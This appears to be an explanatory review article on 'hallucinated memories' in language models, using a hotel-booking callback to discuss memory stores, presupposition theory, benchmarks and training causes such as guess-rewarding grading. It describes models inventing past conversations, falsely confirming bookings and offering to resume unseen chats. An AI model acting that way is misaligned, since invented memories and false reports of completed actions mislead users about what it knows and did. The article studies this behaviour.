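# Hallucinated memories in language models: inventing an earlier fact to fit a text that refers back to one

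## What counts as a hallucinated memory

A hallucinated memory is a specific claim about earlier events or messages that a language model presents as remembered but that the record does not support. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Researchers use "hallucination" for many kinds of false or unfounded output from these programs, most often false statements about the world. A hallucinated memory is a narrower kind, which arises when a text refers back to an earlier event ("as we agreed on Monday") and the model, with no record of that event, invents an account of it.

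### One request in three situations

Suppose a user tells an assistant that can make reservations, "Book the same hotel as last time." The user assumes there was a last time but doesn't name the hotel. The right response depends on where, if anywhere, the name appears.

The name may appear earlier in the same conversation. If the user mentioned a pleasant stay at the Harbour Hotel ten messages ago, the assistant should book that hotel, and asking which one the user means would be a mistake. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, flags an assistant that asks again for something the user has already provided, such as a confirmation number.

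The hotel's name may instead appear only in a conversation from March that the software saved. The assistant should search the saved conversations, check that the hotel it finds is from the user's last stay, and then book. If it can't search them, it should tell the user and ask for the name.

The user may also never have named a hotel in any conversation. The assistant should then say that it found no earlier stay and ask which hotel the user means. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that captures conversations and answers questions about them, included this situation in every session of its pilot test. Participants asked about something the assistant had never captured, and the assistant was supposed to say explicitly that the memory was unavailable. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) uses a harder form, in which the test conversations circle around a topic without ever giving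 the detail needed to answer the question. The user might have praised the breakfast and complained about the lift without naming the hotel. A search then returns plenty of relevant text that doesn't contain the answer.

Before any search, the model's input is the same in the saved-conversation case and the never-named case, so it cannot distinguish them. Always asking the user is right in the never-named case but needlessly unhelpful in the saved-conversation case. A model that always names a hotel will occasionally be right by luck.

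A *callback* is wording that refers to something said or done earlier, or takes it for granted (linguists call the latter presupposition). Its *antecedent* is the earlier fact or event it points to. The *record* is everything people and software actually said and did earlier, against which a claimed memory can be checked. A callback is *supported* if its antecedent is in the record and *unsupported* otherwise.

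*Abstention* means saying that the antecedent cannot be found, or asking for it, instead of supplying one. A *false denial* is a claim that no antecedent exists when the record contains one. "You have never told me about a hotel" is a false denial if the March conversation exists. "I can't see our earlier conversations; which hotel was it?" is an abstention, and it is accurate if the assistant has no way to search them.

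The definition also excludes replies that openly guess, such as "Did you perhaps mean the Grand Plaza?", and replies too vague to check, such as "Welcome back!" But an assistant that books the Grand Plaza and reports "Done, same hotel as last time" has made a specific claim about the past, even without writing "I remember".

The assistant's own account of events cannot show whether such a claim is true. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal assistants, applies this principle to the user turns in its dialogues. A checker receives a complete list of the acts the assistant has carried out and flags any user turn that assumes an act missing from the list, such as a booking, even if the assistant claimed to have carried it out.

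### Where a remembered fact can come from

A hotel name in a reply has three possible sources. One is the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to encode what the model learns from its training text. The weights hold a lot of information about hotels, including which names sound right for a business traveller in a given city. They normally hold nothing about where this user slept in March, and chatting with the model does not change them. An invented hotel usually comes from the weights, which helps explain why it sounds plausible.

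Another source is the *context*, the text the model can read while it answers. In a chat this normally includes the earlier messages, but only because software puts them there. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so the application must either send the earlier turns again or use a service that keeps them and passes them on. One code sample in the guide is a callback. A program first requests a joke and then sends "Explain why this is funny." The second request includes the identifier of the first response, because without it the model could not read the joke that "this" refers to.

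The context window is the maximum size of the context, which developers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). The guide gives 128,000 tokens for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A conversation longer than the window doesn't fit in full, and a model can overlook information even in a shorter one. *AI amnesia*, a newspaper explainer (Kumari, 2026), describes an experiment by a software engineering blog in which models were more likely to miss information in the middle of a long context, or to mix it up with other parts of the input. So a model will probably find a hotel that the user named ten messages ago but may miss one named three hundred messages ago.

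The remaining source is a *memory store*, which holds saved conversations, notes or summaries outside the context for a system to search or insert. ChatGPT users can control two forms of it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information the system draws from past chats, and warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of those chats. OpenAI has also described a background process called "dreaming", first introduced in April 2025, that builds a memory state from many conversations in the chat history. Because a store of this kind condenses the record, the March conversation could be reduced to "prefers small hotels near the station", which is true but does not answer the request.

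Without software of this sort, a model has no access to past conversations. Its weights have not changed since March, and its context contains only what the application has sent today. As Kumari says, the application has to provide the earlier information again. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which compares errors of language models with human psychopathology, likewise describes earlier models as keeping no autobiographical memory across sessions unless someone provides it. The model can still write "Last time you stayed at the Grand Plaza," because the sentence only has to be a likely continuation of the text, which it may well be after a request for the same hotel as last time.

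### Errors that look similar

Suppose the assistant answers, "I've booked the Grand Plaza, where you stayed in June. It has a rooftop pool." If the hotel has no pool, the last sentence is a false claim about the world, and the user can check it on the hotel's website. If the user didn't stay there in June, the claim about the stay is also false, but the error can be found only by checking the record, because the hotel exists and other people do stay there in June. A model's score on general-knowledge questions is therefore weak evidence about its hallucinated memories.

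Distorted recall is more closely related to hallucinated memory. The antecedent exists, but the reply gets part of it wrong. For example, the user stayed at the Harbour Hotel in March, but the assistant recalls a stay in May. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) creates such errors for its tests by taking a true statement from a conversation and changing exactly one concrete detail, such as a name or a date, to something plausible but wrong. Because the callback is supported, the error does not count toward the hallucination rate, which is the share of unsupported callbacks that a model answers with a hallucinated memory. The remedy is also different, since the assistant has to read the saved entry more carefully rather than admit that it has none.

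The boundary is blurry in practice. *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways a system can write a bad entry into its own memory store. It may invent the entry outright, storing "User is a senior PM at Google" when nobody mentioned a job title. Or it may exaggerate something real, storing an anxiety disorder when the user mentioned stress at work. The user never mentioned a diagnosis, so a later reply that refers to "your anxiety disorder" is as unsupported as one about the job at Google.

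Fiction differs from both because the user wants the invention. Someone who asks a model to play an old school friend and then writes "Remember that summer in Lisbon?" is inviting it to make up the summer. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, list inspiration for creative writing among the possible uses of hallucinated text. But the user has invited invention only within the story. If the same user steps out of it and asks what name the friend had in the opening scene, the answer must match the earlier text. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of memory in long character dialogues, makes this distinction in its test instructions. For direct questions about the history, the model must use only the history supplied, must not role-play, and must answer "I don't know" if nothing relevant is there.

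Some authors prefer "confabulation", a psychiatric term for a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "hallucination" wrongly implies that a model perceives something. Sui and colleagues also report the argument that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental health disorders. Its technical meaning is unsettled. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for wrong answers that persist regardless of any changes made while the model is running.

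### Callbacks in real conversations

People talk to assistants as if the assistants remembered earlier conversations. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for evidence of this in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat suits the question because the chatbot's published configuration included no tools and users could not create accounts, so the model could not see any earlier session a user relied on.

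O'Brien and colleagues kept the 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models selected candidates for review, and at least one researcher checked each one. Removing duplicates and conversations in other languages left 754. In 450 of these, the user appeared to expect something that the assistant could not do. The most common expectation, in 221 conversations, was that it could read web pages. Eight conversations were labelled "Session Memory", the category for prompts that treat a separate earlier conversation as available.

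The count of eight is low partly because of the coding rule. The prompt had to refer explicitly to another session, with a phrase such as "last time", "previous chat" or "yesterday", and the user must not have pasted in the missing material. Annotators left out cases where a user mentioned a script that appeared nowhere in the conversation, because the user may have forgotten to paste it. "Book the same hotel as last time" would have met the rule, but "book my usual hotel" probably would not. The initial automated screening could also miss cases. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat all their counts as lower bounds and warn against reading them as prevalence rates.

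The assistant's replies varied. One user had forgotten a system message (a chatbot's standing instructions) and asked for a reminder of the one "that I passed on to you earlier". The assistant answered that it retained nothing between interactions and that the user would have to provide the message again. Another user opened by asking it to redo the previous programming problem with the answers in dollars and cents. The assistant asked for more detail, which the user supplied, but didn't mention that it had no memory of the problem. A third user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The assistant accepted this and asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?"

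The replies to the first two users are abstentions, although only one of them told the user why. The physics reply is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues list it under fabricated compliance because the assistant offers to resume a conversation it could not see, but the reply makes no specific claim about that conversation's content. The next reply would contain a hallucinated memory if the user agreed and the assistant resumed with an invented point about pendulums. None of the session-memory exchanges that the study recounts includes such an invented detail. The study is good evidence that people refer back to material the model cannot see, but it provides almost no evidence of how often models respond by inventing that material.

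Its larger categories give some reason for concern. By a simple word-pattern count, the assistant explicitly refused in 62.9% of conversations where users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those where they expected it to read the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in a text channel it is hard to fake a picture but easy to falsely claim to have read a page. A past conversation is also text, so one would expect the refusal rate for requests that rely on one to be closer to the rate for web pages, though eight cases are too few to test that.

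*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a constructed test, comes closer to the example of the never-named hotel. It includes 200 questions that ask an assistant to confirm something the user never told it, such as "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" A language model graded the replies, with scores expressed as percentages from 0 for full deference to 100 for complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 with no memory system and between 22 and 27 with each of four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without one and between 14 and 17 with one.

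The gap probably overstates the harm that memory systems do. Human reviewers kept a question only if the reply with memory seemed inappropriate next to the reply without it, so the selection itself accounts for some of the gap. Both models are also well behind current ones. The questions in Hu and colleagues' test already contain the false memory, so the model only has to agree, whereas the hotel request leaves out a name that the model must make up.

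## How a callback takes an earlier fact for granted

A callback such as "Book the same hotel as last time" asks for a future stay, but it makes sense only if the user has stayed at a hotel before. The user presupposes that earlier stay, treating it as already settled instead of putting it forward for discussion. If the user had written "I stayed at a hotel in March", the assistant could have questioned that statement directly.

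A presupposition usually survives when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", from which a listener learns that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still takes the theft for granted but leaves open whether the knave did it. Similarly, "Don't book the same hotel as last time" and "Did you book the same hotel as last time?" both take an earlier stay for granted. Even the answer "No, I booked a different one" accepts the earlier stay, just as "yes" would. To challenge it, the assistant has to say that it has no record of an earlier stay instead of answering yes or no.

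### Wording that points back

Words and constructions that carry presuppositions are called triggers, and they are common in everyday language. The following triggers matter most for callbacks.

| Trigger | Callback | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | "Send it to the address I gave you." | The user gave an address. |
| "Again" | "Book the Harbour Hotel again." | There was an earlier booking there. |
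| "Still" | "Is the Lisbon trip still on?" | The trip was on before. |
| "Too" | "Book a room for Priya, too." | Somebody else's room has already come up. |
| Change-of-state verb | "Stop copying my manager on these emails." | The manager has been getting copies. |
| "As I said" | "As I said, the room must be quiet." | The user said so earlier. |

The negation test works poorly for "too" and "as I said". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too", it is unclear whether "too" falls inside the negation. "As I said" is a borderline case because the user openly states, in an aside, that they said something. But the aside isn't the point of the message, so a reply about quiet rooms still leaves it unchallenged.

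Even the meaning of a definite description, such as "the cat", depends on the earlier conversation. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis imagines talking in a room where a cat named Bruce is dashing about, so "the cat" means Bruce. After several sentences about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, "the cat" means Albert. Likewise, after ten messages about the Harbour Hotel, "the hotel" means the Harbour Hotel.

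### Accommodation and its limits

Speakers constantly presuppose things their listeners have never heard, and the conversation rarely breaks down. Lewis explained this with a rule of accommodation. When a remark requires a presupposition that is missing, the participants tend to start treating it as settled at that moment, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. He contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not turn them into the required four.

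*What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) gives the example of someone who arrives late and says, "I had to take my daughter to the doctor." Listeners who didn't know the speaker had a daughter now take it for granted. Von Fintel writes that listeners do this when they have no opinion of their own and trust the speaker to know, or when they don't care enough about the point to interrupt. The first condition normally holds when a user mentions their hotel stay, since users know where they slept and have little reason to lie about it.

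Barbara Abbott objects that accommodation is needed so often that the underlying theory, on which speakers presuppose what everyone already shares, may be mistaken. Von Fintel replies that listeners need to share the presupposition only by the time they add the speaker's point to what they accept, and that they can acquire it from hearing the sentence. Simons (2003), in *Presupposition and Accommodation*, argues that on the view of Robert Stalnaker, who developed much of this theory, speakers' interests, rather than the requirements of sentences, drive accommodation.

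But willingness to cooperate isn't always enough. Von Fintel points out that listeners cannot accommodate facts that no change of mind could bring about, such as the actual history of the conversation. I can decide to believe that you have a daughter, but if you say "as I told you this morning" and we did not speak this morning, nothing I decide can make that conversation have happened.

Saul Kripke's best-known example concerns the "too" in "Tonight, John is having dinner in New York, too." Without a context, the sentence is odd, even though a great many people have dinner in New York every night. So "too" must require more than somebody else dining there. The conversation must already have brought a particular other diner to the listener's attention, and the listener cannot simply assume one. Linguists were building on this argument in the 1980s, long before it was published in Kripke (2009),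 *Presupposition and Anaphora*.

Sæbø writes in *Anaphoric Presuppositions and Zero Anaphora* that Scott Soames and Irene Heim extended the argument to "again" and "stop". Whether it applies to "stop" is still disputed. In *Preconditions and Projection*, Roberts and Simons (2023) derive the presuppositions of change-of-state verbs such as "stop" from what the verbs mean, without requiring an earlier mention. There is also no agreed explanation of why "too" is so hard to accommodate.

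Yet a novel can open with Kripke's sentence and no reader will mind. Von Fintel compares such a reader to someone who joins a conversation halfway through. The newcomer can ask what has happened so far, or join in and reconstruct it bit by bit, dropping guesses that later remarks rule out. A model that receives "Book the same hotel as last time" with no earlier messages is in much the same position. Reconstruction works for the reader of a novel because later pages correct the wrong guesses and nothing depends on them in the meantime. But an assistant that guesses a hotel and books it acts before anyone can correct the guess.

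### Some hotel or a named hotel

Even when accommodation works, it doesn't provide all the details the assistant needs. In another of Lewis's examples, a person with complete authority over someone else announces that some forbidden actions are now permitted. By the rule, some of them become permitted. "Some – but which ones?" Lewis asks. He suggests that it might be the ones closest to being permitted already, but concedes that the rule does not determine the answer. Similarly, accepting the user's presupposition lets the assistant assume there was an earlier hotel, but doesn't supply its name.

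Listeners often assume more than a sentence requires. Heim's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is "John read a book about Schubert and wrote to the author." A listener accepts that there is an author and also infers that this person wrote the book John read. That inference is based on what the speaker has just said, but the sentence doesn't include the author's name, so someone who said that John had written to a Professor Keller would be making the name up.

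In most conversations the gap does no harm, because nobody needs the daughter's name to accept the excuse for being late. "Book the Harbour Hotel again" is similarly harmless. "Again" presupposes an earlier booking, but the user has named the hotel, so an assistant with no record of that booking can still make the new one. The assistant would hallucinate a memory only if it added something like "I've asked for the balcony room you liked."

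"The same hotel as last time" is different because nobody can carry out the request without the hotel's name. An assistant that asks for the name accepts only that the earlier stay happened, while one that books the Grand Plaza also makes up which hotel it was.

Trust in the user also has limits. If a customer writes "Waive the fee, as you promised yesterday," the assistant has good reason to check the record before accepting even that there was a promise, because the claim is about what the assistant itself did and the customer gains if it is believed.

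### Tests with false presuppositions

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether language models accept false presuppositions (*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*). They wrote 1,104 German prompts, each placing a politician at a rival party's conference. They varied the trigger (23 expressions of seven types, including change-of-state verbs and possessives), the embedding (a plain question, a negation or a "possibly"), the pair of parties and the plausibility of the scene. Each model answered every prompt three times, and human annotators judged whether each reply rejected the false presupposition, accepted it or left this unclear.

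GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84.08% of replies, Llama-3-8B in 15.55% and Mistral-7B in 2.44%. (The paper's text gives 50.05% for Llama, but its tables do not support that figure.) One question was whether the far-right AfD had resented the fact that its politician Tino Chrupalla held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama replied that it had, and that some AfD members had criticised this as cooperation with a party they reject. Llama took the language course from the question and added the critics itself.

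The choice of trigger had no consistent effect. Embedding lowered Llama's rejection rate from 20.51% for plain questions to 9.36% for those with "possibly", but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's. Plausibility affected both models. GPT-4o rejected 94.33% of unlikely scenes, such as karaoke, but 73.72% of likely ones, such as a speech. People behave similarly. As Sieker and colleagues note, a listener will more readily accept that a speaker has to take their dog to the vet than that they have to take their penguin. An earlier hotel stay is about as ordinary as owning a dog, so it should also be easy to accept.

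*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), a companion study by the same team, tested whether models fail because they lack the relevant facts. The team took the positions of four German parties from an official voting-advice tool. They asked about each position directly and also built 882 loaded questions on the pattern "Did the voters find out that the party is in favour of ...?", with the party's position reversed. On the loaded questions, GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38.1% of replies, Llama in 20.7% and Mistral in 10.4%. GPT-4o may have scored much lower than in the conference study because, again, the false claims were more plausible, since a wrong party position is less absurd than a politician performing for the opposition. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

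Knowing the facts helped GPT-4o but did not solve the problem. When it had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the reversed version in all three replies for 52.69% of the loaded questions. When it had answered only two or three correctly, roughly what guessing would produce, it accepted the presupposition in all three replies for 40.62% of them. The second result is more relevant to callbacks, because a model without the record doesn't know the answer either. Lachenmaier and colleagues counted an admission of ignorance as a rejection, so GPT-4o could have scored well by saying that it didn't know.

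Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, used newer models and a conversation that resembles a callback more closely. The user first asks whether the model knows a certain film, then which character and scene are the model's favourites, and then, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" By saying "the scene", the user takes for granted that it exists. When the film was *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene, GPT invented one. If a model does not confirm the scene at once, the user repeats that they mean the one with an explicit reference to Hitler, which adds pressure but no evidence. Dutta and colleagues ran this conversation on 1,000 popular films and estimate that 11.6% of them contain such a reference.

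The main procedure, HAUNT, has three steps. A model writes two true and two false statements about a film. It then judges statements of this kind without seeing the labels, and may answer "I don't know". Finally, a user presents the model's own two false statements as favourite scenes. The table shows how often each model confirmed a Hitler scene and how often it went along with its own false scenes.

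| Model | Hitler scene, first question | Hitler scene, after both questions | Own false scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | very few |

When asked directly, DeepSeek had correctly classified 91.66% of its own film statements as true or false, excluding "I don't know" answers, so ignorance can't explain most of its later agreement. Results for 1,000 novels were similar. The figures are somewhat noisy because another language model graded the conversations and nobody checked every supposedly false scene against the film.

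GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted their own false scenes far better than the Hitler question. This is probably because a false plot point contradicts something specific in the film, whereas ruling out a passing mention of Hitler requires knowing that it occurs nowhere in the script. Unsupported callbacks pose the same difficulty because the earlier fact they refer to is absent from the record.

All three studies test knowledge of the world or of published works. A model's weights can hold that knowledge, but not what a particular user said last month. This difference could make models more likely to accept a callback, because nothing they have learned contradicts it. It could also make them less likely to, because developers can train a model to reply that it cannot see earlier conversations, whereas no single reply would work for questions about films. The percentages therefore don't carry over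 to callbacks, but three general patterns probably do. Models accept plausible presuppositions more often, they differ widely from one another, and one that accepts a presupposition may go on to invent details. Newer models are not reliably better, at least in this test, where the older GPT-4o confirmed fewer Hitler scenes than GPT-5. All the models in these studies have since been superseded.

### The cost of challenging everything

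A model could have scored 100% in both political studies by rejecting every presupposition. Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected replies to true presuppositions but did not analyse them. The Hitler question gives some evidence that models wrongly reject true presuppositions. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in 9.2% of films, fewer than the estimated 11.6% that contain a reference, so if that estimate is right, it must have missed some real ones. With callbacks, the corresponding mistake is to deny an earlier fact that is true.

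Accommodation also makes conversation bearable. Abrusán (2020), in *Presuppositions*, asks readers to imagine speaking a language without presuppositions and to try rewriting the first sentence of *Wuthering Heights* in it. In such a language, the hotel request would become something like "I have travelled before. On my most recent trip I stayed at a hotel, and at only one. I would like you to book it." An assistant would soon lose its users if it demanded this of them, or if it answered "Move my three o'clock, I have to take my daughter to the doctor" by saying it had no record of a daughter.

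Presuppositions can even be the most useful part of a message. In an example from Stalnaker (1973), someone asks a baby's parent, "How old is he?", and the parent answers, "She is ten months old," which corrects the mistake about the baby's sex without making an issue of it. A user who writes "Book my wife into the Harbour Hotel, too" may be telling the assistant for the first time that he has a wife, and the sensible response is to accept it.

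Von Fintel's two conditions suggest that an assistant can accept a presupposition when the user is in a position to know whether it is true and the reply doesn't depend on any missing detail. The mention of a wife meets both conditions, but the request to book the hotel from last time meets only the first, because the assistant needs the hotel's name to book it.

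## Why the model supplies the missing fact

If an assistant accepts that the user has stayed at a hotel before and tries to book "the same hotel", it needs a name that nobody has given it. It could ask, but several aspects of how developers train and grade language models make it more likely to invent one. Researchers have studied these causes mainly with questions about the world, such as people's birthdays, so applying them to earlier conversations takes some inference.

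### What usually follows a callback

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that did. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue.

In ordinary text, a reference to an earlier event is usually followed by a detail that fits it. When a manager emails her secretary to ask for the same hotel as last time, the secretary remembers the hotel and names it in the reply. Replies such as "I have no record of an earlier stay" are rare, because people mostly say "last time" to someone who knows about it. The text may contain no record of the earlier stay, so the model learns to answer such requests with a name even when it has no information about the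 stay.

Suppose a base model receives the hotel request with no earlier messages. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I've booked the ...", followed by a name | 60% |
| "Done!" or similar, with no name | 25% |
| "Which hotel was that?" | 15% |

Suppose also that after "I've booked the", the Grand Plaza has a 12% chance of coming next and hundreds of other hotels share the rest. The chance of a reply that names the Grand Plaza is then 0.60 × 0.12, or about 7%. The question is twice as likely as that reply, but the model names some hotel four times as often as it asks, because the small chances of all the hotels add up. The model can be very likely to name a hotel even when it is very uncertain which one.

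Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting the model to the distribution of text. They reject the explanation that models make these errors because they write one word at a time, which makes it too late to ask which hotel after "I've booked the". They point out that people also speak one word at a time. If 60% of the replies in the text it had learned from named a hotel, a model that chose whole replies at once would still name one 60% of the time.

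Their proof treats the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judge counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. It faces a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and the share it gets wrong is its misclassification rate. The model's own rate of errors when it writes then satisfies

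error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it. Pretraining tends to make it small. The term before it is often small too, as it is for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates and one right one. When both terms are small, a model that can't distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones must also produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

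A private hotel stay is as arbitrary as a birthday and normally doesn't appear in the training text at all. But the theory counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so a base model can abstain about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, which is probably seldom after a callback. The proof also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so the proof doesn't rule out teaching an assistant to ask through later training.

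In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the co-authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical". Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) show the behaviour in practice in *From Architecture to Output*. They gave 200 obscure factual questions to two base models, Pythia and Mamba, each with 2.8 billion weights. Each model answered three correctly. Pythia answered 187 incorrectly and Mamba 195, so they hardly ever declined to answer. Each prompt began with three sample questions and answers, which probably made another answer the likely continuation. A callback may well have a similar effect.

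### Tests that reward a guess

Developers then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. This post-training can include examples of admitting ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

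Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but they suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also blame accuracy-based evaluation for rewarding unwarranted guesses.

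As a remedy, they propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0. Guessing then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer only if its confidence is above the stated threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Naming the Grand Plaza with 12% confidence would lose about 2.5 points on average.

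The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from scoring. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI cautiously says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

The argument about factual questions extends to memories only with a further assumption. One possibility is that factual tests teach models a general habit of answering, which they carry over to callbacks. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish it. The other possibility is that developers also score replies to callbacks in a way that rewards invention. Suppose a user asks to book the same hotel as last time. A grader who has the record would give the model little incentive to invent a hotel, because the invented one would rarely be right. But a grader without the record can't tell that the hotel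 is wrong, and a confirmed booking looks like better service than asking which hotel the user meant, so an invented name could earn full marks every time.

Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't cover cases like this, because it defines an error using only the prompt and the response. A hallucinated memory is an error because the record of what came before doesn't support it, and that record may not appear in either one. They suggest adding "hidden context" in future work. They do point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

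In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) provide experimental evidence that rewards can reinforce invented facts. They used reinforcement learning to train six open models on factual questions. The model writes several attempts at each question, each with reasoning and a final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Success depends only on the final answer, so training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. In the paper's illustration, a model briefly places Mount Everest in Arizona before giving a correct answer. Depending on the model and dataset, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact.

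Atmakuru and Goyal took false statements from successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false fact among the options. After training rewarded the attempts, models chose the false fact 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. On general-knowledge questions, retracting the false statement later in the same reasoning made almost no difference. When "None of the above" was an option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before.

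These effects are modest, and choosing an option differs from writing the false fact unprompted, although the probability of writing it also rose. This kind of training can't teach a model where a particular user slept in March. But if a model's reasoning includes the guess that the user "probably means the Grand Plaza" and its reply then earns a reward, the same mechanism would reinforce the guess along with the reply. This remains a prediction, because Atmakuru and Goyal's questions were about general knowledge and the contents of stories and articles.

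### Recognising an unfamiliar name

A model could resist these pressures if it detected that it lacked the fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a mechanism in small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

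The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

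Ferrando and colleagues then altered these features while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller overall effect, but it could turn a refusal into a hallucination. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but the altered model made up an answer.

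In the proposed circuit, early layers combine the parts of a name. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, then pick out facts about that name and carry them to the place where the answer begins. When the unknown-name feature is active, it reduces these heads' attention to the name, so they retrieve less. The researchers found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training put an existing signal to a new use. The effects on refusals were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

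This circuit probably would not help with the hotel request. Ferrando and colleagues tested names, not references to earlier conversations, and they caution that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts. "The same hotel as last time" contains no unfamiliar name that could activate the feature. The missing item is an event, so the model would have to detect that nothing in its context matches the description.

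Recognizing a name could even mislead the model. If the Grand Plaza is a well-known hotel, the model has many facts about it, but none of them show who stayed there. This might also help explain why GPT invented a Hitler scene for *Good Will Hunting* in the film test described earlier, since the film is famous and only the scene is unknown. For callbacks, though, weak recognition is the most speculative of the causes discussed here.

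### Consistency with the text so far

Once the assistant has written "I've booked the Grand Plaza", those words become part of its context, and everything it writes next has to fit them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues showed that a model that gives a wrong answer may go on to support it with further false claims, which it identifies as false when asked about them separately. They called this snowballing. One explanation is that the first answer keeps the model from using correct information it has.

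Sadi and colleagues tested that explanation by editing models' answers. They asked three post-trained models 200 obscure factual questions and found 111 answers in which a clear factual error led to further claims. They cut off each answer at the first wrong fact, inserted a replacement and let the model continue. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%.

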